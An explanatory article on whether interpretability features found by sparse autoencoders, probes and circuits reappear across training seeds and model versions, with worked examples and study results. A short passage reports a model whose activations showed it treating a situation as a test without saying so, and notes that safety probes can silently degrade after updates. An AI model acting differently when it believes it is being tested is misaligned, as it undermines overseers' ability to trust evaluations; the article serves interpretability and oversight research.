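# Whether interpretability features stay stable across AI model versions, and whether future systems will be harder to interpret

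## What a feature is, and what it means for one to stay the same

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A network such as a large language model doesn't follow rules written by developers. Instead, training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs its task well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges. Researchers can record every number in the finished network, but the raw numbers are unreadable, so researchers look for features, which are internal patterns that seem to stand for concepts such as a city, a programming error or a tone of voice.

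Developers update and replace their models often. A map of one model's features helps with the next model only if the same features are still there, or if researchers can find their counterparts with reasonable effort.

### From neurons to directions

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The list typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. In some parts of the network, each entry is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Many analyses instead use the residual stream, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as the channel where the contributions of successive layers accumulate.

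The simplest hope was that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some do: early work on image models turned up neurons that respond to cars or to wheels. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and the best-known example fires both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them they turned from single neurons to directions. A list of $n$ activations is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mix of the entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a set of activations $h$ as a sum,

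$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. One motivation was an older finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language system: subtracting the list for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, yet a language model seems to handle far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue placed 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If only green is active, with strength 1, a reading along the red direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. This false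 signal, called interference, does little harm if the colours seldom occur together and a later step discards negative readings. Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference in small artificial networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When features were present on nearly every input, the trained networks represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

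Superposition is still a contested hypothesis about large models. Much of the field came to accept it because of the tangled neurons in one image model. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the tangling to flaws in that model's architecture and to weak tools, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements made nearly all the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret.

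Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, found no satisfying formal definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which seemed too loose, or as any property that humans understand, which would exclude whatever a network discovers that humans have not. They preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition makes stability awkward to measure, because a feature must reappear across large networks to count as one. A more neutral usage does not assume that features reappear.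 It treats a feature as a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that some analysis identifies as representing a concept, meaning a thing in the world or in language. The concept of a bridge can then persist from one model to the next while the feature for it moves, splits or disappears.

Three common tools rely on directions. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. In the linear form that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, training on labelled examples yields a list of weights $w$, one for each activation. The probe's score for a text of $n$ tokens is the average

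$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, and the system raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. A steering vector works in the other direction: researchers add it to the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of such control amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, in Amodei's example, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

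### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together, using only a few features at a time out of a large set, its dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, give the standard form. The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary:

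$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ tests for one feature, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the entries of $z$ set how much of each direction is added to the copy. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original and the copy. A related score, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the activations that the copy captures.

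A small error alone does not settle which features to use. Take activations (1.2, 1.6) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, rebuild the point exactly, and so does (0.6, 0.8) by itself at strength 2. Something has to favour the shorter description. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

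$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The two-feature description has a penalty of 2.8$\lambda$ and the single-feature description has a penalty of 2$\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the penalty also pushes every active strength towards zero, including the correct ones. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the best strength for the single feature is 1.9 instead of 2.

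Gao and colleagues used a TopK rule instead. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This fixes the number of active features and removes the systematic shrinkage, but a feature that never makes the top $k$ receives no training signal and goes dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their tests. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations. Even that dictionary was incomplete. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its language modelling fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

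SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Researchers can train a second dictionary on the same model, changing only the seed, and check whether the two dictionaries contain the same features.

### Matching two dictionaries

The entries of a dictionary come in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that anyone can shuffle an SAE's features without changing anything it does, so feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers have to pair features by resemblance, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

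$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose one dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another contains (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three have length 1, so we can calculate the similarity of two directions by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results. The similarity between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The similarity between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6. Under the common threshold of 0.7, (0.8, 0.6) counts as the same feature as (0.6, 0.8), and (1, 0) counts as a different one.

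The threshold is a convention and corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In two dimensions, random directions would often pass this test. Real activations have many more dimensions, so random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 768 activations per token, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. This chance level is a null baseline, the score a comparison would give if the two sides shared nothing.

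Features matched above the threshold also tend to agree in meaning. In one pair from Paulo and Belrose, with a similarity of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In another pair, with a similarity of 0.10, one feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest available partner responds to single characters inside longer words.

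Matching rules also differ in strictness. Paulo and Belrose assign partners one to one, and count a feature as shared only if its encoder row and its decoder column both match the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares only decoder columns and allows several features to have the same nearest neighbour. They found almost the same matches with one-to-one pairing. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations and estimated, for each feature, the share of other runs in which a match appears. They call a feature stable if that share is at least 95%, and unstable if it is at most 5%.

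Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for a failed match. The second dictionary may have missed something, or it may describe the same region of activation space along other axes. Suppose the first dictionary has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No pair across the two dictionaries has a similarity above 0.67, so every feature fails the test. Yet both sets are perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, so each can exactly describe any point the other can.

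### Four comparisons, and two kinds of version

A claim that features are stable, or unstable, can refer to at least four experiments.

| Comparison | What differs | Does cosine similarity apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, analysed twice | Only the analysis, for example the SAE's seed | Yes, both dictionaries describe the same activations |
| Two models trained separately | The weights, and perhaps the data | No, each model has its own axes |
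| Models of different sizes | The weights and, usually, the number of activations | No, and lists of unequal length do not even permit the calculation |
| Successive versions of one product | Depends on how the developer made the new version | Sometimes |

The difficulty of comparing features across separately trained models follows from an argument by Elhage and colleagues. Take a model whose activations are pairs of numbers, rotate every pair by 90 degrees, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input, but a feature that lay along (1, 0) now lies along (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0. In some parts of a network, such as a transformer's residual stream, nothing ties a concept to a particular axis, so nothing pushes two training runs toward the same orientation. Researchers therefore compare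 separately trained models in other ways. For example, they check whether two features fire on the same texts, or they train a crosscoder, an SAE-like network that learns one dictionary for both models.

A new model version can be either an update or a successor. To make an update, the developer trains the existing weights further, for instance to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. A successor is trained from fresh random weights and often has a different size or design. An update starts with the old axes, so it makes sense to check whether an old direction still works. In a successor, the old direction means nothing until someone has found a way to translate it. Readers can't tell from a product name or version number whether a model is an update or a successor.

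Researchers sometimes use a dictionary made for one version of a model on a later version. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention a benchmark that applied a dictionary made for the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to the instruction-following version, because no matching dictionary existed. They see this as a reason for caution about the benchmark's results for that model.

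Two dictionaries can disagree because of the models or because of the tool, and only a control can show which. Paulo and Belrose kept the model and the data fixed and still found, in one large dictionary, that only 30% of features recurred under a second seed. If two SAEs on an old model share 60% of their features, while an SAE on the old model and one on its update share 55%, most of the 45% mismatch across the update would have appeared without it. Without the 60% baseline, the mismatch would suggest that nearly half the features vanished in the update. Joint dictionaries have their own artefacts. Shi and colleagues recount that some crosscoder features that seemed to belong to only one of two models were partly a product of the crosscoder's training objective.

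The same weights do not always produce exactly the same activations, because hardware rounds differently depending on numerical precision and how many requests it processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes across three open models. Changing these settings altered 0.076% of classifications when the probes were applied to the end of the user's prompt. The effect was larger once the model was writing, because rounding sometimes changed a word and the texts then diverged. On those texts, 12.9% of classifications changed. If a probe's outputs change after a release, the cause may therefore include different text or serving conditions as well as different weights.

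### What can carry over after a release

Labels, probes and audits all depend on how much of a model's internal layout stays the same between versions. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to describe them because there were too many for a human team. The descriptions still apply to a new version if its features match the old ones. Otherwise, researchers have to find and describe the features again, which is expensive. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary of features typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. According to Shi and colleagues, training one public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

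Stability matters more immediately for probes because they already run in products. Research by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed probes that monitor for misuse of Gemini, the company's main family of models. Such a probe is a set of weights fitted to one model's activations. When that model is updated, the probe may keep working or may degrade without any visible error. It will not run on a successor that has a different number of activations. If the number is the same, the probe will run, but its scores will have no established meaning.

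The same issue affects whole audits. Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" that would detect tendencies such as deception before a model's release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early tool of this kind, which turns activations into written descriptions. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its text did not mention one. Both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under study, so the method carries over to a new model more readily than the trained tool does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now puts more weight on inspecting activations directly, partly out of concern that models'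 written reasoning will reveal less of what they compute.

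## How many features return when the same model is analysed again

When researchers train a second SAE on the same model, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the SAE training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds on several layers of GPT-2. Each seed changed both the SAE's starting weights and the text samples, and the paper found the training runs robust. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier GPT-2 work in which more than 90% of features recurred, but in their own experiments, which used larger dictionaries and the newer TopK rule, a much smaller share did.

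### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose began with Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. They trained two SAEs on the output of its sixth feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens of Pythia's own training text. Both received the same text in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

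Pairing the features one to one is difficult because two features may have the same best partner. Suppose feature A has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while feature B has a similarity of 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Taking the closest pair first joins A to X and leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.0. Joining A to Y and B to X gives 1.6. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the pairing with the highest total. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 in both runs. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

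The similarities formed two clusters with few features in between, so most features either had a recognisable counterpart or had none. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder runs, and 0.33 for those that had different partners.

The 30% figure comes from Llama 3 8B, the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. The experiment cannot show how much of the lower overlap, if any, is due to the larger model, because the dictionary was also four times as large as the one for Pythia. On Pythia alone, enlarging the dictionary reduced the overlap.

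A feature missing from one repeat might still appear in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. The share of features found in only one SAE fell from nearly 60% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would stay unique however many SAEs were added, though nine are weak evidence for that extrapolation.

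Unshared features can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the second dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, so anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the legal-language feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

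### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With a single repeat, a feature either returns or does not. Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 SAEs to estimate how likely each feature is to return. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary, 64 of them active at a time, and 1 billion tokens of text. One run served as the anchor and the other 95 as repeats. For a feature $i$ in the anchor run, with direction $e_i^{(0)}$, the estimated reappearance probability is

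$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The maximum picks out the closest feature in run $k$. The term in braces is 1 if that feature reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A feature is stable if it returns in at least 95% of repeats, which means a match in 91 or more of the 95 runs, and unstable if it has a match in four at most. For a feature with a true return rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

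In this setting, 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell between the two cut-offs. The average reappearance probability was about 75%. This average is more comparable to the 42% for Pythia, since both measure how many features match in a typical pair of runs. The 52% includes only features that return nearly every time.

The type of SAE made a large difference. The comparison below includes JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

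| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
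| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The older ReLU design is the most stable but captures the least of the activations. That trade-off explains only part of the difference in stability. ReLU with 91 active features and TopK with 32 have almost the same explained variance, but 76% of the ReLU features are stable, compared with 62% for TopK. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. In TopK, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but made the dictionary less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect on Pythia.

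When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for the 64-feature TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising, but more and more slowly.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by deleting random sets of stable or unstable features from the SAE's output. They measured the loss of explained variance, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token after they put the damaged reconstruction back into the model. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the team deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, deleting unstable features changed both measures only slightly, while deleting stable ones did much more damage.

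These tests are good evidence that the repeatable features in a TopK dictionary carry most of its information about ordinary text. They are weaker evidence that an auditor can ignore the other features, because an average over general web text gives little weight to a feature that matters in one rare situation, and safety auditors are often looking for rare situations.

The team also ran a control on a GPT-2 with random weights. If the SAE method alone produced stability, features should return there too. Most did not, and the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. Features from the untrained network could still receive high scores for their automatic descriptions, so a convincing description does not guarantee that a feature will return.

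### An average instead of a count

Counting matches requires a cut-off, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a score that does without one. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $F$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{F} \big|\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

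where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In spite of the name, the score does not correlate how two features fire. It is the average cosine similarity under the best pairing, ignoring sign. It reaches 1 only if the dictionaries contain the same directions in some order.

The score is an average similarity across pairs of features, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of features are shared. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, all features pass a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the score is still 0.8, but only half the features pass.

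Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. TopK and a close variant scored highest, at about 0.80. They presented this as a reply to the pessimism that followed the 30% result, and it does show that a percentage from one setting should not be generalised to all SAEs. However, they searched over settings for each type and kept those that scored highest across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a researcher would get by default.

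They also checked whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. A language model described both features in a sample of pairs, and a model then rated how alike the two descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, received an average rating of 8.3. Pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Artificial data allowed a stricter test because the researchers knew its true features. With as many features in the dictionary as in the data, TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the ReLU design. With twice as many dictionary features as true ones, TopK's similarity to the true directions was still 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The spare features had different but equally acceptable directions in each run, so two analyses can disagree without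 either being wrong.

Song and colleagues support this with a theorem for an ideal case. It covers TopK SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly, when the data are varied enough and no two different sets of feature strengths within the TopK limit produce the same activations. Any two such SAEs must contain the same features, apart from order and scale. SAEs trained on language models reconstruct imperfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them.

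Song and colleagues find TopK more repeatable than ReLU on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues find the opposite. A likely reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many features that hardly ever fired. These features matched badly and lowered the average.

### How much agreement chance produces

An average similarity also has to be compared with chance. Two random directions in GPT-2 have a similarity of about 0.04, but each feature is matched with the closest of thousands, which raises the chance level. For $F$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the best similarity is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F / n}$. With 16,384 features and 768 activations, as in GPT-2, this gives about 0.16. The 0.80 for Pythia-160M, which also has 768 activations, is far above that.

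*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, reports every stability score next to the score of random dictionaries under the same measure. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations, the reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show whether another seed would reproduce the dictionary. Longer training brought the feature directions into agreement, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

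In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu traced this delay in a tiny network trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73. That is numerically close to the Pythia score but only 2.44 times the random baseline, which implies a baseline of about 0.30. The baseline is high because the network has only 128 activations. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training.

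Liu also found a case where the similarity between runs was misleadingly high. Some training recipes restart features that have gone dead. In the arithmetic network, restarting them raised the similarity to 0.888 at the tenth pass, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts. A measurement taken at the tenth pass would have made the method look almost perfectly repeatable.

The usual quality scores do not replace a comparison with chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 in a test of how well a few features identify a given concept. If random parts lower the scores so little, a good score on these tests is almost no evidence that the same features would return.

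### What moves the percentage

The threshold has the most obvious effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of features counted as stable fell for every type of SAE they compared, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A figure for shared features is therefore incomplete without the threshold used.

Whether partners must be exclusive matters much less. Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose got almost the same matches from one-to-one pairing as from a simple nearest-neighbour search. The match rate does depend on whether a match requires close similarity or only a consistent choice of partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, with 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pointed to the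 same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had both similarities above 0.7. At 5 million tokens, the figures were 67% and 2%. These SAEs differed in their training data, so the numbers are not seed-to-seed rates, but they show how much the result can differ between two reasonable definitions of a match.

The same data explain some of the most alarming results. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched across seeds at a threshold of 0.7. They counted a pair only if each feature was the other's nearest neighbour. That rule is strict, but not strict enough to account for such a low rate. Undertraining is the more likely cause, because their SAEs used activations from only 1.5 million tokens, about 0.15% of the 1 billion in the main GPT-2 runs and well below the smallest budget in Ghosh and colleagues'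 tests.

Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, to isolate the effect of the starting weights. A second laboratory would normally change the data order as well as the starting weights, so published rates from runs with a shared order may overstate the agreement it would find.

Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same seed. Another group had used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that group's positive results depend on the shared seed.

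Even features that match by the usual threshold may not be interchangeable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into lists of numbers. The test removes a feature from the network's activations, separately removes the matching feature found in another seed's dictionary, and compares the two changes in the output. A pair passes if the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the original change. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, the rates were 59%, 79% and 89%, and no other pair passed.

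Features can look much more repeatable when compared by direction than when compared by which images or texts activate them, partly because a feature's direction does not determine when it fires. For one type of SAE trained on the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.69 between matched directions, but a correlation of only 0.28 between how strongly the matched features fired on the same inputs.

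### What a fixed model cannot show

All these experiments hold the model constant, so a high return rate shows that the analysis reliably finds something in one set of weights. That could be a concept every language model needs or a quirk of that training run, since an SAE would recover either one just as reliably. The control on an untrained GPT-2 shows that stable features depend on what the model has learned, but it doesn't show whether another model would learn the same thing.

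A low return rate also doesn't measure how much two models differ. It is the baseline for comparing them, and the pruning experiments show how easily that baseline can mislead. Borobia and colleagues set a fraction of a model's weights to zero and matched the original model's features to those of the pruned copy. With light pruning, 50% to 80% matched, many times the rate between two analyses of the same unpruned model with different random seeds. They interpret the gap as evidence that their measurements reflect real effects of pruning. But a model's features should not match those of an altered copy better than they match features from a second analysis of the same model. They used seed 0 as the reference for the pruning comparisons, and the result would make sense if the analyses of the original and pruned models started from the same weights.

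None of these language models has more than about 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed counts come from GPT-2, a model from 2019. A failed match between runs also does not prove that they found different information. In GPT-2, the unstable features of separate runs mostly lie within the same regions of activation space.

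## Why repeated analyses disagree, and what makes them agree more

The main explanation for disagreement between runs is that several sets of directions can describe the same region of activation space equally well. An SAE learns only one of these sets, and its random starting weights can determine which.

### Different axes for the same space

In the earlier three-dimensional example, one dictionary had the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other had the rotated set

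$$a = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad b = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad c = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

No feature in either dictionary has a match in the other, although both dictionaries cover the same space. For example, the activations (3, 3, 0) equal three times the first feature plus three times the second in one dictionary, and $4a + b + c$ in the other.

Sparsity can favour one dictionary over the other. The point (3, 3, 0) needs two active features in the first dictionary and three in the second. If most activations in the region lie along the original axes, training will favour the first dictionary. If they spread evenly in all directions, no rotation has an advantage, and the outcome depends on the seed.

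Ambiguity also arises when many features share few dimensions. Song and colleagues' theorem guarantees matching dictionaries only if no two different sets of feature strengths produce the same activations. Even three directions in a plane break this condition if two can be active at once, because a mix of any two can produce the same activations as the third alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They first asked how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy, using a measure called effective rank:

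$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the features' total spread along the $k$-th of a set of perpendicular axes, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining spread as possible. If the features spread equally along 10 axes and no others, the effective rank is 10. In equally large samples from GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the effective rank was about 620 for stable features and about 500 for unstable ones.

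The smaller region was much the same in every run. The main axes of one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own axes did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary worked about as well on a dictionary from another seed, though its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was only around 0.7.

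Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "wr", while stable features more often respond to phrases such as "no longer" or to grammatical roles. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable features. English words can be grouped by their letters in many ways, and predicting text may not require any particular grouping, so repeated analyses may find different ones.

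To test whether shared dimensions can cause instability, the team built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared from one seed to another only about 25% of the time.

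Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that low rate. Twenty directions scattered around a plane leave few gaps as wide as 45 degrees, so if both runs' features had stayed in the plane, nearly all would have had a match above 0.7. The learned features must also have included components outside the plane. Consistent with this, the low-rank regions of different runs were more similar than chance would predict, but not identical. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the experiment demonstrates one way unstable features can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

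### Curved concepts and dictionaries of different sizes

Some concepts may have no natural axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts whose values change gradually or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved surface, or manifold. The days of the week form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The curve also affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved the activations step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly.

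An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. It can use two features as axes for the plane that contains the loop, with both contributing at most points, or it can tile the loop, with each feature covering its own stretch. A tiling can start anywhere on the loop, so two runs may place their features differently. Three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle, and so can three others shifted by 60 degrees, but the closest match between the two sets has a similarity of 0.5. With twelve features 30 degrees apart, the largest possible shift is 15 degrees, and every feature has a match with a similarity of at least 0.97. Two runs on the same loop can therefore fail the matching test with a coarse tiling and pass it with a fine one.

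Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions. Those features also overlapped in irregular ways. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree because features can tile a curve in several valid ways. This link is an inference from the geometry, since their main experiments vary the type of SAE instead of the seed.

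The size of the dictionary changes the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. One such feature, from the 1,536-feature dictionary, was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other features increased the error because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and they reduced it only after the researchers removed their counterparts.

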